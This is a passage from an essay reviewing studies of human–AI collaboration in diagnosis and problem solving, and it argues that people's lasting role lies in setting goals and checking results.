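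Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had already made on 2,133 written cases and combined them by formula with the answers of five language models. The five models together did better than 85% of the doctors, but adding a single doctor's answer still generally improved the result, because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of cases.

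In that study, a formula weighted each source by its past accuracy, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the machine, and a doctor could contribute what she knew without overruling a better answer. This suggests that people often know something useful but are poor at judging when to insist on it. It also means that the doctor would supply information to the system rather than be in charge of it. The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer gaps for doctors to fill.

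Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the discouraging averages partly reflect how the experiments were designed. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that a typical participant did about 30 trials, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Participants therefore had no way to discover when to trust the AI. When they received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It did worse by about the same amount when they received explanations without feedback. The gain is uncertain, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback, but people probably need to find out when a machine is wrong in order to learn to work with it.

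The most encouraging result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analyzed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. Alone, people got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even a small model that scored 39% by itself raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

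Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. People who were better at guessing what the AI knew got more out of it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. This supports the idea that some abilities belong to a partnership. It also fits Hutchins's view that a group's performance depends on how its members communicate. But the study used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and far stronger models exist now. A person who can improve on the 71% that GPT-4o scored alone might add nothing to a model that scores 98%.

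These averages don't cover work that neither partner could do alone, because Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with the better partner requires a separate score for each. The Riemann proof may be such work, since nobody knows whether Alpöge or Claude could have found it without the other. The human contribution could be largest in these projects, but they are also the hardest to study, because nobody can repeat them many times with and without the mathematician.

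### Choosing the destination

Accuracy tests measure a person's performance as a component of a system whose goal is already set. The ship Hutchins watched was going to Seattle, and a satellite receiver could have shown the crew where they were, but not whether they should go to Seattle. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the human contribution likely to last is judgment, which it divides into knowing what to want and being able to check the result.

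People who know what to want are in a stronger position than the doctor in the example, because a more accurate machine doesn't automatically take over that role. They remain the ones the system is supposed to serve, like passengers on a ship they can't steer. But passengers reach Seattle only if whoever controls the ship takes them there. The theory of distributed intelligence can't guarantee that, because it describes how a system thinks but not whose wishes it follows.

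Checking is more fragile. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* warns that people have to maintain the skill deliberately, or checking becomes "a signature on someone else's work". If the doctor stopped making diagnoses herself, she would correct a smaller share of the machine's mistakes. Her contribution would shrink both because the machine made fewer mistakes and because she caught fewer of those that remained. A hospital could slow this by having doctors diagnose some patients before seeing the machine's answer and then telling them who was right, though it would have to pay for the extra time.
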